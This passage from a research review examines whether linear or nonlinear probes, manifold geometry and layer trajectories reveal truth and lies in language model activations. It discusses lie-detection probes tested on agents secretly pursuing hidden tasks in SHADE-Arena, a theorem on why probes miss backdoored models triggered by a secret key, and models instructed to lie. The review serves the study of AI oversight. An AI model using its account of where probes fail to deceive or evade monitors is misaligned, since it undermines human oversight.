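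Finally, Bhandari and colleagues tested how many dimensions the network needs by retraining it on only the directions along which Gemma's training activations were largest. With 256 of the 2,304 dimensions, it did as well on PopQA as with all of them, at 0.656. The score fell to 0.618 with 128 dimensions, 0.585 with 64 and 0.540 with 32, and with 16 it was no longer significantly above chance. On TriviaQA and HaluEval, the network still scored 0.69 and 0.68 with 16 dimensions. So a test on familiar questions can miss the loss of information that matters for obscure ones.

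This does not show that knowledge of obscure facts takes up 256 dimensions, because the method chooses directions by the size of the activations, which may have little to do with truth. A single truth direction could be spread thinly over hundreds of these directions, and keeping only the largest would then remove most of it. When Cho and colleagues used the labels to choose dimensions, they needed at most eight. Bhandari and colleagues also retrained only the neural network on the reduced activations, so we cannot tell from the drop whether the lost information was linear.

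### Does the network read the answer or compute it?

The label in these experiments has the same form as the agreement example, where c is whether the model's answer is correct and t is the appended word. If the model stores c and t only as separate linear features, a network that multiplies them will beat any linear probe at predicting the label, even though correctness itself is represented linearly.

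The linear probes scored above chance, up to 0.71 on TriviaQA, so the activations contain some linear information about the agreement. One plausible explanation is that these small models compute whether the appended word fits, but not very reliably, and the network improves on this by combining c and t itself. Another is that the models represent the agreement in a curved way. The scores are consistent with both explanations, and Bhandari and colleagues acknowledge they haven't ruled out the first.

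If the network does multiply, the balanced labels no longer protect it from shortcuts. Suppose that half of the answers are short, and that 70% of the short answers and 30% of the long ones are correct. Length alone doesn't predict the label, because every answer appears with both words. But a probe can predict agreement for short answers followed by "True" and long answers followed by "False", and disagreement for the rest. It will be right 70% of the time without any information about the facts. A linear probe that has only length and the appended word can't form this rule, but a neural network can. Balancing may therefore have removed a shortcut for the linear probes but not for the network. The network's success on HaluEval makes a shortcut specific to TriviaQA less likely, though a habit such as giving longer answers when unsure could carry over between datasets.

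Researchers could distinguish these explanations by training a linear probe and a network only on the items that end in "True". For those items, the label is the same as correctness, so neither classifier has to multiply the two features. If the linear probe did as well as the network, the network's earlier advantage came from combining the features. If the network still outperformed it, that would be much better evidence of nonlinear structure or of a nonlinear shortcut.

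Bhandari and colleagues don't report this comparison. The closest result is an appendix plot of linear probes for plain correctness at the last token of the answer. The plot covers only the TriviaQA validation questions and has no accompanying table of scores. For Llama and Qwen, the discriminant analysis used only 20,000 examples, a sample size that lowered its score by 0.03 to 0.05 in the main experiment. So the claim that a linear direction misses part of the models' knowledge remains unproven.

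### Why other comparisons disagree

Other studies have found smaller advantages for neural networks, or none. Adarsh, Maistro and Lioma (2026), in *How Context Shapes Truth*, compared four kinds of probe on four models with 3 to 12 billion parameters. They instructed each model to support or refute a statement, took the activation just before the model began to write, and labelled that activation by whether the text that followed was true. Two linear probes, logistic regression and the support vector machine, were the most accurate, and the neural network did worse.

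This label also depends on whether the instruction matches the statement's truth, since a model writes something true if it supports a true statement or refutes a false one. The strong linear results therefore suggest that the models had already combined the instruction with the truth of the statement. This evidence is limited because a probe can also be accurate by detecting the instruction alone. If 70% of the statements in a dataset are false, a probe that detects only the instruction to refute is right 70% of the time. The datasets were also small, with 500 to 1,736 statements each, and a neural network can easily overfit so few examples when each has thousands of coordinates.

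Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026) made a much larger comparison in *Telling FIBS*. They assembled about 163,000 conversations, half of which end with the assistant asserting something it should believe to be false, for example because a document earlier in the conversation contradicts it. They then trained probes on models as large as Kimi K3 and Qwen3.5-397B. Two of their designs train a probe at each of six layers and average the scores. These designs differ only in that one uses linear probes and the other uses small neural networks with 256 hidden units, which can learn a nonlinear boundary. The table shows the average AUROC of the six probes on held-out conversations.

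| Model | Linear probes | Neural networks |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-397B | 0.925 | 0.956 |
| Nemotron-3 Ultra | 0.969 | 0.982 |
| Kimi K3 | 0.923 | 0.917 |

Hollinsworth and colleagues chose the training settings using Qwen. With better settings for Kimi K3, the neural networks for that model reached 0.946, so neural networks could lead on all three models.

The linear probes may not have reached their best scores. In the hyperparameter search, their loss on held-out data fell from 0.620 to 0.339 as the learning rate increased, and the highest rate tested was the best. Hollinsworth and colleagues expect that a wider search would have lowered the loss further. The same goes for the neural networks, so it is hard to say how the gap between the two would change.

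The results were mixed on new material. In SHADE-Arena, an AI agent works on a task for a user, and in some runs it also pursues a hidden task the user did not ask for. After each step, the model is asked whether it did anything it wasn't asked to do, and the probe reads its activations on that question. On Kimi K3, the neural networks had an AUROC of 0.94 and the linear probes 0.89. With thresholds that wrongly flagged 1% of innocent steps, the networks caught 31% of the steps taken after the agent had begun its hidden task, and the linear probes caught 16%. On Nemotron-3 Ultra, the linear probes caught 46% and the networks 39%. Combining many layers and tokens generally helped more than using small networks.

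In about three quarters of the training conversations in *Telling FIBS*, the assistant first answers honestly or dishonestly, the user asks something like "Did you answer accurately?", and the assistant replies "Yes" or "No". Whether that reply is a lie depends on both the reply and the honesty of the first answer. Some of the networks' advantage over linear probes could therefore come from combining the two, but the linear probes' high scores indicate that large models already do most of this combining internally.

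Liang and Wang (2025), in *Neural Probe-Based Hallucination Detection for Large Language Models*, also replaced a linear probe with a neural network, which uses activations from near the end of the model to estimate whether each token is part of a hallucination. Bhandari and colleagues cite the paper as another case in which a neural network did better than a linear probe.

The results may disagree because networks help when a model generates its answers freely but not when the answers are prepared in pairs. Lee, Seo and Lim found no difference on prepared answers, where linear probes already score very high. A model's own mistakes are harder to detect, because they were plausible enough for the model to generate. But this can't fully explain the disagreement, since the networks in *Telling FIBS* scored highest on held-out conversations that were mostly not written by the model under study.

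| Study | What the probe judged | Training examples | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lee, Seo and Lim | Prepared answers | Several thousand | No difference |
| Adarsh and colleagues | Text the model was about to write as instructed | At most a few thousand per dataset | Linear probes ahead |
| Hollinsworth and colleagues | Mostly text from other sources | About 153,000 | Networks usually ahead |
| Bhandari and colleagues | The model's own answers | 643,000 to 1.22 million | Network usually ahead |

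The amount of training data fits the pattern better. Networks have far more weights to learn, and they beat linear probes only in the two studies with more than 100,000 examples. Those two studies also used agreement labels, which favor a classifier that can multiply. Nobody has changed one of these factors while keeping the others fixed. One such test would train both kinds of probe on prepared and self-written answers to the same questions, with the same number of examples and a plain correctness label.

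### Measuring what the probe learns by itself

The activations contain no information beyond what is in the prompt and the model's weights, and a powerful enough classifier could learn much from the prompt alone. For example, given enough labelled sentences about cities, it could learn geography from the labels. Its accuracy would show that the activations identify the city, not that the model knows where the city is. *Designing and Contextualising Probes for African Languages* (2025) gives a similar example, in which a probe for parts of speech could learn that "walk" is a verb without detecting the word's role in the sentence.

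Hewitt and Liang proposed a way to measure this in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (2019). A control task gives each word a random label and keeps that label wherever the word appears. The labels mean nothing, so a probe can learn them only by recognising each word and memorising its label. Selectivity is then

selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

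For truth, the control could be a coin toss for each city that fixes the label of every sentence about it, in both the training and the test data. Suppose two probes get these results:

| Probe | True or false | Random label for each city | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 90% | 60% | 30 points |
| Neural network | 93% | 85% | 8 points |

The network is more accurate than the linear probe on the real task, but it is also very good at memorising cities. If some cities appear mostly in true sentences, memorising them could account for much of its accuracy. The linear probe's 90% accuracy is therefore better evidence that the activations encode truth.

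Hewitt and Liang found that linear probes for parts of speech were about as accurate as neural networks and more selective. On a harder task, detecting grammatical links between words, the neural networks were more accurate. Constraining these networks could make them more selective with a fairly small loss of accuracy, although dropout, the most popular way to do this, often did not help.

Control tasks also have problems. In *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020) argue that giving each word a random label makes the task unnatural. The word "love" can be a noun or a verb in real text, but it would always have the same label in the control. A probe does best by memorising the labels and guessing the most common one for any new word. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) also questions the assumption that success on a control task comes only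 from the probe. Its method, which prompts the model instead of training a separate classifier, reached 74% on a control task and 94% on the real one. By this measure it was the least selective method tested, although another experiment in the same paper had suggested the opposite.

*Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) offers an alternative to selectivity. It measures how many bits it takes to transmit the labels to someone who already has the activations. A probe that needs complicated weights or a lot of training data to find the pattern requires more bits, even if its final accuracy is high.

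The larger problem for the dispute over neural networks and truth is that an ordinary control task tests whether a probe can memorise, not whether it can combine features. A neural network probe might be bad at memorising random labels and still be able to multiply two features, c and t. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, treats high selectivity as a sign that the representation encodes the property. That inference is too strong when the probe could be computing the property by multiplying two others.

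A better control for the experiments by Bhandari and colleagues would replace correctness with something irrelevant, such as whether the question begins with "Who". The label would be 1 if the question begins with "Who" and the appended word is "True", or if neither is the case. There is no reason for a model to compute this label. If a network predicts the label well and a linear probe can't, the network is multiplying features itself, and it could be doing the same with correctness.

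A control can also target a suspected shortcut. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) takes activations from a model's written reasoning and trains probes to predict which of them will help the model answer the same question directly. Activations from early in the reasoning help more often, so a probe could succeed by detecting position. The control shuffles the labels among activations at the same position, which preserves the relationship between label and position but removes any other pattern. The real probes beat these controls by an average of 0.28 AUROC on Llama-3.1-8B and 0.26 on Qwen2.5-7B. One could likewise test whether a network uses answer length by shuffling the correctness labels among answers of similar length, appending "True" and "False" as before, and checking whether the network still does well.

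### What interventions and proofs can settle

Researchers often test whether a model uses a linear probe's direction by changing the activation along that direction. The results of such tests are harder to interpret with nonlinear methods. In causal abstraction, a researcher proposes a simple algorithm that the model might follow and a map from its activations to the algorithm's variables. They swap the value of one variable between two inputs, translate the result back into an activation, and check whether the model's output changes as the algorithm predicts.

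Sutter and colleagues showed in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (2025) that this test is uninformative if the map can take any form. With nonlinear maps, the predictions were correct more than 80% of the time even in models with random weights. A flexible enough map can arrange the activations to fit the algorithm, so a researcher may find structure that the model doesn't have. Allowing only linear maps reduces this risk but may miss a nonlinear representation.

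It would make sense to fix a nonlinear truth probe's size in advance and run the same procedure on a randomly initialised copy of the model. The copy has not been trained on any facts, so any success the probe has on it must come from the labels and the wording of the prompts. This comparison would not rule out the multiplication problem, because a trained model might represent c and t separately while the random copy doesn't represent c at all.

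More flexible probes may also fail to detect some kinds of misbehaviour. In *Why Safety Probes Catch Liars But Miss Fanatics* (2026), Haralambiev argues that a model which believes its harmful behaviour is good has no internal conflict for a lie detector to find. He supports this with a theorem about models that misbehave only on certain inputs. If the rule that selects these inputs looks random to anyone without a secret key, no efficient method can predict them noticeably better than chance. He extends the result to all efficient probes, including nonlinear ones.

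The theorem assumes that one-way functions (easy to compute but hard to reverse) exist, as most cryptographers believe. It also assumes that the model's rule is as complex as a cryptographic one, but there is little evidence that ordinary training produces such rules. Even if both assumptions hold, the extension to probes is doubtful. Haralambiev reasons that activations can't make prediction easier because they are efficiently computable from the input. But the model computes them with its weights, which contain the secret rule. If the model behaves differently on the selected inputs, some of its later activations must also differ, and a probe might be able to detect the difference.

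## Do beliefs lie on curved surfaces inside a model?

A classifier's score shows how well the classifier separates two sets of activations, but it reveals little about the shape they form. Researchers who study the shape directly have found circles for weekdays and months, and curves for a model's estimate of an average. A model's belief about whether a statement is true might also lie on a curve, and a linear probe might then measure it poorly.

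### Curved surfaces and flat boundaries

A manifold is a set of points that looks flat from close up, such as a circle or the surface of a globe. The surface of a globe is two-dimensional in this sense, because latitude and longitude are enough to specify a position on it, although the globe sits in three-dimensional space. Activations might likewise lie on or near a surface with ten dimensions inside a space with thousands. Mabrok (2026), in *Latent Semantic Manifolds in Large Language Models*, describes such a surface by a function

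h = Φ(z)

where z is a short list of coordinates on the surface and Φ turns them into a full activation.

The tangent plane at a point is the flat surface that best matches the manifold nearby. It contains the directions in which an activation can start to move without leaving the manifold. Curvature measures how fast the tangent plane turns along the manifold, so it is zero on a flat surface and 1/r on a circle of radius r. Multiplying every activation by 100 divides the curvature by 100 without changing the shape, so the relevant measure for a probe is the total turn between the points it has to compare.

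A linear probe can rank statements by a model's confidence even when the model represents that confidence along a substantially curved path. Suppose confidence rises from 0 to 1 along a quarter circle from (1, 0) to (0, 1). The second coordinate rises throughout, so a probe that reads only this coordinate ranks every statement correctly. For a curve in a plane, some direction gives the right ranking as long as the curve's tangent directions span less than 180 degrees. On a full circle, the projection onto any direction rises along one half and falls along the other, so no linear probe ranks every statement correctly. Steering is more sensitive to curvature. Adding a small multiple of (0, 1) raises confidence at the start of the quarter circle, but at the end the same vector is perpendicular to the curve.

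Curvature can help a linear probe. A flat boundary can't separate the middle of three groups on a straight line from the other two, but it can if the line bends into an arc. *The Shape of Beliefs* (Sarfati, Bigelow and colleagues, 2026) makes a related point with a surface shaped like a spiral staircase. A flat boundary can separate groups that differ in their position along one axis, however much the surface twists, but it fails for some other groupings on the same surface. So whether a linear probe works depends on both the surface's shape and how the labels are arranged on it.

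### Weekdays: a ring or seven spokes?

The best-known curved feature is the circle of weekdays in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*. Engels and colleagues grouped similar vectors in the dictionaries of sparse autoencoders and looked at the shapes each group could produce. In GPT-2 and Mistral 7B, they found circles with the days of the week in calendar order. They count a feature as multi-dimensional only if no rotation splits it into statistically independent parts or parts that never occur together. Latitude and longitude, for instance, might count as two separate features if they vary independently.

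The circle of days of the week is linear in the sense that it lies in a flat plane, so a linear probe with two outputs can read a day's position on it. But no single direction puts the days in order. A straight line in the plane can separate any run of neighbouring days, such as Saturday and Sunday, from the rest, but not Monday, Wednesday and Friday from the other four.

Engels and colleagues also tested whether models use the circle, with prompts such as "Two days from Monday is". Mistral 7B answered 31 of 49 questions correctly and Llama 3 8B answered 29. The researchers replaced the day's position on the circle with that of another day and set the rest of the activation to its average. In early layers, this changed the answers almost as much as replacing the whole activation. GPT-2 also has the circle but answered only 8 questions correctly, about as many as it would by guessing, so a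 model can have the circle without being able to calculate with it.

In Mistral 7B, the phrase "very early on Monday" moved the activation for Monday towards Sunday, and "very late on Monday" moved it towards Tuesday. This suggests that the circle represents time continuously.

Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026), in *Spokes, Not a Ring*, came to a different conclusion, mainly from Llama-3.1-8B. They drew a smooth curve through the average activations of the seven days of the week and moved activations along it in equal steps at layer 2. The model's output hardly changed near each day and changed quickly in between. The regions of low sensitivity also extended inwards and outwards from each day, like the spokes of a wheel. At layer 28, close to the output, the change was smoother. This may explain why *Manifold Steering* (Wurgaft et al., 2026), which intervened at a late layer, found smooth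 changes.

Clock times also gave little support to the continuous reading. In sentences that named a time and a day, 99.8% of the variation between hours lay outside the plane of the circle. Within the plane, the time shifted an activation by at most 6.3 degrees, while neighbouring days were 44 to 60 degrees apart. Phrases unrelated to time, such as "very rainy", caused shifts of similar size. In prompts such as "The train leaves on Wednesday at around", moving the activation halfway to a neighbouring day changed the predicted hour by less than 0.02 hours. Moving it equally far outside the plane, along a direction from "early" to "late", changed the predicted hour by one to two hours.

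The experiment closest to belief used sentences such as "Usually on Monday, sometimes on Tuesday, her flight leaves." Activations stayed near the line from the ring's centre to one of the two days and moved 21% to 27% closer to the centre. If position on the ring encoded uncertainty, an even split between two days should instead lie on the arc between them. Direction seemed to encode the day, and distance from the centre seemed to encode how strongly the sentence favoured it. Intensity works the same way in the additive version of the linear representation hypothesis. However, the sentences describe how often a flight leaves on each day, which is different from the model being unsure about a fact.

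Gupta and colleagues also looked at about 33,000 excerpts of web text that ended in a weekday. Activations for the same day were widely scattered, but mostly because the preceding text shifted all seven days together. Subtracting this shift reduced the scatter from 0.65 to 0.23 times the radius of the ring and left seven clusters.

These results are strong evidence against a continuous ring for weekdays, but weekdays are a poor test of curved features in general. There are only seven weekdays, so gaps are less surprising than they would be for colour or confidence. Part of the sensitivity pattern comes from the weekday names among the model's possible outputs, although a weaker version remained when Gupta and colleagues excluded those names.

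### Circles from compressed linear features

A network can produce a circle without representing anything continuous. Prieto and colleagues showed this for the months of the year. In Wikipedia text, "January" occurs together with "December" and "February" more often than with "August". If a network has too few coordinates to give each month its own perpendicular direction, it can save space by keeping only the strongest patterns in these correlations. Suppose that the correlation between two months depends only on how far apart they are, and falls smoothly with distance. The strongest patterns are then a sine wave and a cosine wave around the year, which place month j at

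(cos(2πj/12), sin(2πj/12))

A network that compressed records of 10,000 words into 1,000 coordinates arranged the twelve months in a circle. A linear decoder could still recover almost perfectly which months a text contained. When the network had more coordinates, it placed the months in perpendicular directions instead of a circle.

Twelve ordinary linear features can therefore look like one curved feature. This network represents a text that mentions both January and February as the sum of their two vectors, and the point between the months on the circle has no meaning of its own.

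Other shapes arise because a network's task requires a certain quantity. Prieto and colleagues trained a small network to tell in which direction one American city lies from another. No pair of cities appeared more than once, so the network couldn't learn a map from which words often occur together. Linear probes trained on some cities still placed other cities correctly on the map. The network's accuracy was 93% when the researchers kept only the map coordinates, and 22%, about the level of guessing, when they removed only those coordinates.

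If statements about historical dates lie on a curve, the curve may represent the dates rather than truth, with true and false statements both following it. One way to check is to shuffle the truth labels within each topic and remeasure the difference in shape between the "true" and "false" groups. Any difference that remains after shuffling does not come from truth. Even if a shape does reflect truth, the model may not use it. Gupta and colleagues cite *Arithmetic in the Wild* (Feucht et al., 2026) as evidence that a model can represent a cyclic concept on a circle without using the circle in its calculation.

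### A model's estimate of an average and a spread

Sarfati and colleagues studied a continuous belief. They gave Llama-3.2-1B lists of whole numbers between 0 and 999, such as "533,460,689,432", drawn at random from a normal distribution that the prompt didn't name. After about 100 numbers, the model's probabilities for the next number closely matched that distribution. The model had in effect estimated the distribution's average and standard deviation, and the researchers knew the correct values of both.

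They collected activations at the commas, where the model predicts the next number. One set of lists had averages from 300 to 700 and a standard deviation of 100. The other had an average of 500 and standard deviations from 20 to 200. When plotted along the main directions of variation at layer 14, the activations for each set formed a smooth, strongly curved line, and the two lines were at right angles. Other models from the Llama, LFM and OLMo families produced similar shapes.

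Linear probes could still read the average. Sarfati and colleagues trained nine linear scores together, one for each average from 300 to 700 in steps of 50, and took the highest score as the answer. On new activations, this was right 87% of the time at the first layer and 99% at the last. Neighbouring probes had similar weights, and the researchers could approximate the weights for 350 from those for 300 and 400 without training a new probe. They therefore treat the probes as samples from a continuous family,

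s(h, μ) = w(μ) · h

where μ is the average and the weights w(μ) turn gradually as μ changes. Each probe covers its own stretch of the curve, like a flat tile on a rounded roof, and together they cover all of it.

A probe trained to separate 300 from 350 became less accurate on higher pairs, such as 400 and 450. Sarfati and colleagues take this as a sign of curvature, but accuracy could also drop if the values lay on a straight line. The probe's threshold is about 325, so on a straight line it would classify both 400 and 450 as "high" and be right half the time. AUROC would be a better measure because it would stay high on a straight line.

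The steering experiments are more convincing. To move the model's estimate from 300 to 500, the researchers added half the difference between the average activations for 700 and 300. The predictions then centred on 500 but were spread much too widely. Moving the activations along the fitted curve instead kept the standard deviation close to 100. A similar method based on the family of probes also worked, though only for averages between about 300 and 500.

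This extra spread is not a mathematical necessity. At the end of its computation, the model rescales the activation, computes a linear score for every possible next number, and turns the scores into probabilities. For a perfect normal distribution, the score of a number x is −(x − μ)²/2σ² plus a constant, where σ is the standard deviation. Averaging the scores for 300 and 700 gives exactly the right scores for 500 with the same σ, because

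½(x − 300)² + ½(x − 700)² = (x − 500)² + 40,000

and adding a constant to every score leaves the probabilities unchanged. So apart from the rescaling, a model with perfect scores could hold all these estimates on a straight line. Llama's scores probably depart from the ideal for numbers far from the average, where errors cost it little during training. The curve is then a fact about how this model represents the estimate, and another model could represent the same estimate without one.

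Sarfati and colleagues also tested whether shifts in the activations add up. Starting from an average of 500 and a standard deviation of 100, they added the shift for a new average to the shift for a new standard deviation. The result didn't match the model's activations for that combination. This is good evidence that the two quantities interact, but the interaction doesn't require a curved surface either. In the ideal scores, the average appears only in the term xμ/σ², so halving the standard deviation quadruples the effect of a given change in the average.

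The researchers switched the average from 300 to 700 after 1,000 numbers. The model's predictions soon centred on 700, but they became much more spread out at first and took about 300 tokens to narrow again. An observer who assumed that all the numbers came from one fixed distribution would have adapted far more slowly, with an estimate of only about 392 after 300 numbers from the new distribution. When the researchers switched back and forth several times, the model adapted faster with each switch.

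The experiments by Sarfati and colleagues give some of the clearest evidence that a belief in a language model can lie on a curved surface, but that belief is about a quantity, not about whether a statement is true. Judging a statement true or false needs at most one number, the degree of confidence. If the model represented confidence along a moderately curved line, a linear probe could still rank statements correctly. The experiments also used only lists of numbers, and Sarfati and colleagues leave open whether the results extend to ordinary language.

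### An intricate shape that a linear map can read

*Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream* (Shai et al., 2024) found a much more complicated shape using only a linear readout. The researchers trained small transformers on tokens from random processes with hidden states. One process had three hidden states, and its current state influenced the next token. Someone who knows the rules of the process but can't see its state can assign a probability to each state. Since these probabilities add up to 1, every possible belief is a point in a triangle.

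Each new token moves the point according to Bayes' rule. For example, suppose all three states are equally likely and produce the next token with probabilities 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1. Seeing that token changes the belief to (0.8, 0.1, 0.1), before accounting for any change of state. Over many sequences, the points form a fractal, a pattern that repeats at smaller and smaller scales. Shai et al. fitted a linear map from the residual stream to the triangle, and the mapped activations reproduced the fractal.

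With only two possibilities, "true" and "false", the triangle shrinks to a line segment. If large language models represented uncertainty about facts in the same way, an ordinary linear probe could read the probability of truth. The experiment doesn't establish that they do, because these transformers were trained only on the output of an artificial process.

The result is compatible with the curves of Sarfati and colleagues. Normal distributions with different averages also form a curve in the space of probabilities, but the average of a distribution is the sum of x · p(x) over all numbers x, which is linear in the probabilities. A model could therefore represent its estimates on a curved surface while one linear probe recovers the average everywhere on it. Fitting a single linear regression to the whole range from 300 to 700 would show whether this is true of Llama.

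### Estimating dimension from neighbours

Intrinsic dimension is the number of independent directions in which data vary locally. A curve can bend through hundreds of dimensions and still have an intrinsic dimension of 1, so a low value doesn't mean that the data lie in a low-dimensional flat subspace.

A common way to estimate it relies on how quickly neighbours accumulate with distance. On a line, doubling the distance from a point takes in about twice as many neighbours. On a plane it takes in four times as many, and in m dimensions 2ᵐ times as many. If Q₁ is the distance to the nearest neighbour, Q₂ the distance to the next, and so on up to Q_T, the estimate is

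m = 1 / (average of ln(Q_T / Qⱼ) for j = 1 to T − 1)

The following examples use four neighbours:

| Arrangement | Distances to the four neighbours | Estimated dimension |
|---|---|---|
| Neighbours spread evenly along a line | 1, 2, 3, 4 | 1.27 |
| Neighbours spread evenly over a plane | 1, 1.41, 1.73, 2 | 2.53 |
| A point far from a small cluster | 9, 9.3, 9.6, 10 | 13.7 |

The first two estimates are too high because they use only four neighbours. With 500 neighbours in the same pattern, they would be 1.01 and 2.01. The estimate in the last row is large because the points in the cluster are all about equally far from the isolated point, and this could happen even if the cluster lay on a single line. The method assumes that neighbours surround the point at a roughly constant density, which isn't true for an isolated point.

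Yin, Srinivasa and Chang (2024), in *Characterizing Truthfulness in Large Language Model Generations with Local Intrinsic Dimension*, used this estimate to detect wrong answers without training a classifier. The 7- and 13-billion-parameter Llama-2 models each answered 2,000 questions from each of four datasets of trivia and reading comprehension. For every answer, the researchers estimated the dimension around the last token's activation from its 500 nearest neighbours, with a correction for uneven density. They predicted higher values for wrong answers, because a wrong answer mixes the human text of the prompt with a continuation less like human text.

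As predicted, the average estimated dimension on TriviaQA was lower for correct answers (about 9) than for wrong ones (about 12). Averaged over the four datasets, the estimate's AUROC was 0.746 for the smaller model and 0.764 for the larger. The best method based on the model's uncertainty, which compares the meanings of ten sampled answers, reached 0.694 and 0.736, and a small neural network trained on labelled activations reached 0.614 and 0.618. Yin and colleagues conclude that the dimension works where truth directions are hard to find, but they didn't report results for a well-tuned linear probe on the same answers, so the comparison doesn't establish that a linear probe would have missed the signal.

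It is also doubtful that the score measures local dimension. Five hundred neighbours are a quarter of each dataset, and detection kept improving as Yin and colleagues increased the number to nearly the whole dataset. A local property should be harder to detect with neighbourhoods that large. A simpler explanation is that wrong answers tend to be isolated, as in the last row of the table. For example, they may be unusual in wording or length, since the automatic grading marks an answer as wrong if it overlaps too little with the reference answer.

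In a later test by Cho and colleagues, local dimension barely distinguished correct from incorrect answers to TruthfulQA questions. When they pooled the answers, the AUROC was between 0.51 and 0.58, on average 0.34 below their simple method based on two class averages. However, Yin and colleagues had scored answers that the model wrote, while Cho and colleagues scored TruthfulQA's prepared answers, both correct and incorrect, which people wrote. If wrong answers have a higher dimension because the model's text departs from human text, as Yin and colleagues suggest, there is no reason to expect a difference between correct and incorrect answers that people wrote.

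The later result doesn't refute the earlier one, but it shows that local dimension is not a general sign of falsehood. Local dimension may help detect when a model is improvising, which is useful for finding errors, but it would miss a fluent falsehood that the model repeats from human writing. Settling the matter would require applying both methods to the same self-written answers, along with a linear probe and a simple measure of how isolated each activation is.

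Cho and colleagues also estimated the dimension of all the activations together, both correct and incorrect. It fell from 20–55 in early layers to 8–12 at the layer where their probe worked best. Probes tended to score better at layers with a lower dimension, but dimension explained only 18% of the variation in scores.

### The curvature of a whole layer

Mabrok proposes that all the activations at a given layer lie on one smooth surface. In six models from the GPT-2, OPT and Pythia families, with 124 million to 1.5 billion parameters, the estimated intrinsic dimension was 1% to 3% of the number of coordinates, and the measured curvature was consistent with a smooth surface.

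A smooth curve can pass through any finite set of points, so fitting a smooth surface to a model's activations is only weak evidence that beliefs lie on one. The proposal is informative only if the surface bends little over the distance between neighbouring activations. Even then, the surface may include regions that no text produces, such as the arcs between the points for weekdays. The surface could also be nearly flat on average but bend sharply in the few directions that matter for truth, so measuring a layer's curvature over all text can't show whether a linear probe for truth will work.

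Mabrok also measures distance on the surface by how much the model's predictions change. If w_t is the vector that the model's output layer uses to score token t, the squared length of a small step v is

variance of w_t · v

over the tokens t, weighted by the probabilities that the model gives them. A step has no length if it changes the score of every token equally, because the predictions then stay the same. This is a sensible measure for studying how a model chooses words, but it is badly suited to latent knowledge. If two activations at the last layer differ only in a belief that the next token doesn't reveal, the distance between them is zero.

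## Does the path of an activation through the layers reveal more than one layer does?

Each layer adds its output to the residual stream, so a statement's activation changes from layer to layer. These activations form a trajectory, and most probes use only one point on it. Two inputs could reach nearly the same point by different routes. For example, a model might represent one answer from early on and keep it, or represent the opposite answer for half of the layers and then reverse. Several researchers have built detectors that use the whole trajectory, and some beat a single-layer linear probe by a wide margin.

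A gain like that could come from the shape of the path, such as how sharply it turns. But it could also come from the detector using many more layers than the probe, or from its usually being a more flexible classifier. To tell these explanations apart, researchers would need to compare the detector with a linear probe that uses the same layers, and few have done so.

### Steps, turns and curvature

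Let x₀, x₁, x₂ and so on be the activations of one token at successive layers. The step length, |xᵢ₊₁ − xᵢ|, is how far the activation moves from one layer to the next. The turning angle is the angle between one step and the next, so it is 0° if the path continues straight and 180° if it doubles back. Curvature is how much the path turns per unit of distance. It describes the path of a single input, unlike the curvature of a surface on which many inputs lie.

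Manson (2025), in *Curved Inference*, estimates curvature at each activation from its two neighbours, a method called central differences. For evenly spaced points, the formulas are

v = (xᵢ₊₁ − xᵢ₋₁) / 2

a = xᵢ₊₁ − 2xᵢ + xᵢ₋₁

κ = √(|v|²|a|² − (v · a)²) / |v|³

where v is the velocity, a is the acceleration and κ is the curvature. Take a path through (0, 0), (1, 0) and (1, 1), which makes a right-angled turn. Here v = (0.5, 0.5) and a = (−1, 1), so |v|² = 0.5, |a|² = 2 and v · a = 0. The curvature is 1 / 0.354, or about 2.83.

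Three points on a line have a curvature of 0 because v and a are parallel, even if the path doubles back, as in 0, 2, 1. So if a model reversed its verdict along a single truth direction, the turning angle would be 180° but the curvature would be 0.

Manson measures lengths and angles with the metric G = UᵀU, where U is the unembedding matrix. The model multiplies its final activation by U to get a score for each possible next token. Under this metric, a step v has length |Uv|, which is how much it would change the token scores if the model applied U directly. Suppose there are only two tokens, and the first token's score is three times the first coordinate while the second token's score equals the second coordinate. The path above then becomes (0, 0), (3, 0), (3, 1), and its curvature drops from 2.83 to 0.76.

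Like Mabrok's metric, this one gives a step no length if it stores a fact without changing any token's score.

### A linear probe can read the steps too

A linear probe can read how an activation changes between layers, provided that it sees more than one of them. For three layers and any weights u and w,

u · (x₁ − x₀) + w · (x₂ − x₁) = −u · x₀ + (u − w) · x₁ + w · x₂

The left side is a linear score of the two steps, and the right side is a linear score of the three activations. So a linear probe on all three activations can compute any linear score of the steps.

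The lengths, angles and curvature of the path are nonlinear functions of the activations, so they could reveal something that a linear probe misses. Suppose one coordinate encodes the truth of a statement at an early layer (1 for true, −1 for false) and the model's planned verdict at a later layer. The coordinate keeps its value if the model is honest and flips sign if it lies. If true and false statements are equally common among both honest answers and lies, the coordinate is 1 half the time at each layer in both cases, so no probe that reads it at only one layer can distinguish them, however flexible the probe is. A linear probe on both layers can't either, because the label is the product of the two values, as in the earlier example with "correct" and "incorrect". The length of the step between the two layers separates them perfectly, because it is 0 for honest answers and 2 for lies.

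Something close to this flip happens. In *Representations in Motion*, Yang, Chan and colleagues (2026) told Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct either to answer honestly or to lie about true and false statements. For each instruction, they computed the difference between the average activations of true and false statements. In early layers, the two differences pointed in nearly the same direction. From about layer 9, the direction under the lying instruction turned away, and by the later layers it was almost opposite to the honest one. The same thing happened when the model agreed with a user's false opinion, and when it had to describe an object's position from another person's point of view.

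However, a linear method could also detect lies. Yang and colleagues recorded an activation's position along three directions at every layer: from false to true, from honest to lying, and from failed to successful lies. A logistic regression on these positions distinguished honest answers, successful lies and failed lies with 90% accuracy, compared with 33% by chance. Its accuracy was 77% on instructions with new wording. Since the positions are linear in the activations, this classifier is a linear probe over many layers.

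It also worked, though less well, when the model was never told to lie. In some scenarios the model played a role such as a salesperson with an incentive to exaggerate. A classifier trained on explicit instructions was 68% accurate there, compared with 82% for one trained on role-play. The main results don't include the same classifier on a single layer, so it is unclear how much the additional layers helped.

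### Curvature and evasive answers

Manson's first paper is about the emotional or moral weight of a sentence, not its truth. It uses 20 sets of sentences to compare wordings such as "practice your delivery repeatedly" with versions that end in "nervously" or "desperately". In LLaMA3.2-3b, words with more weight made the activation's path curve more and its steps longer. The effect was less clear in Gemma3-1b.

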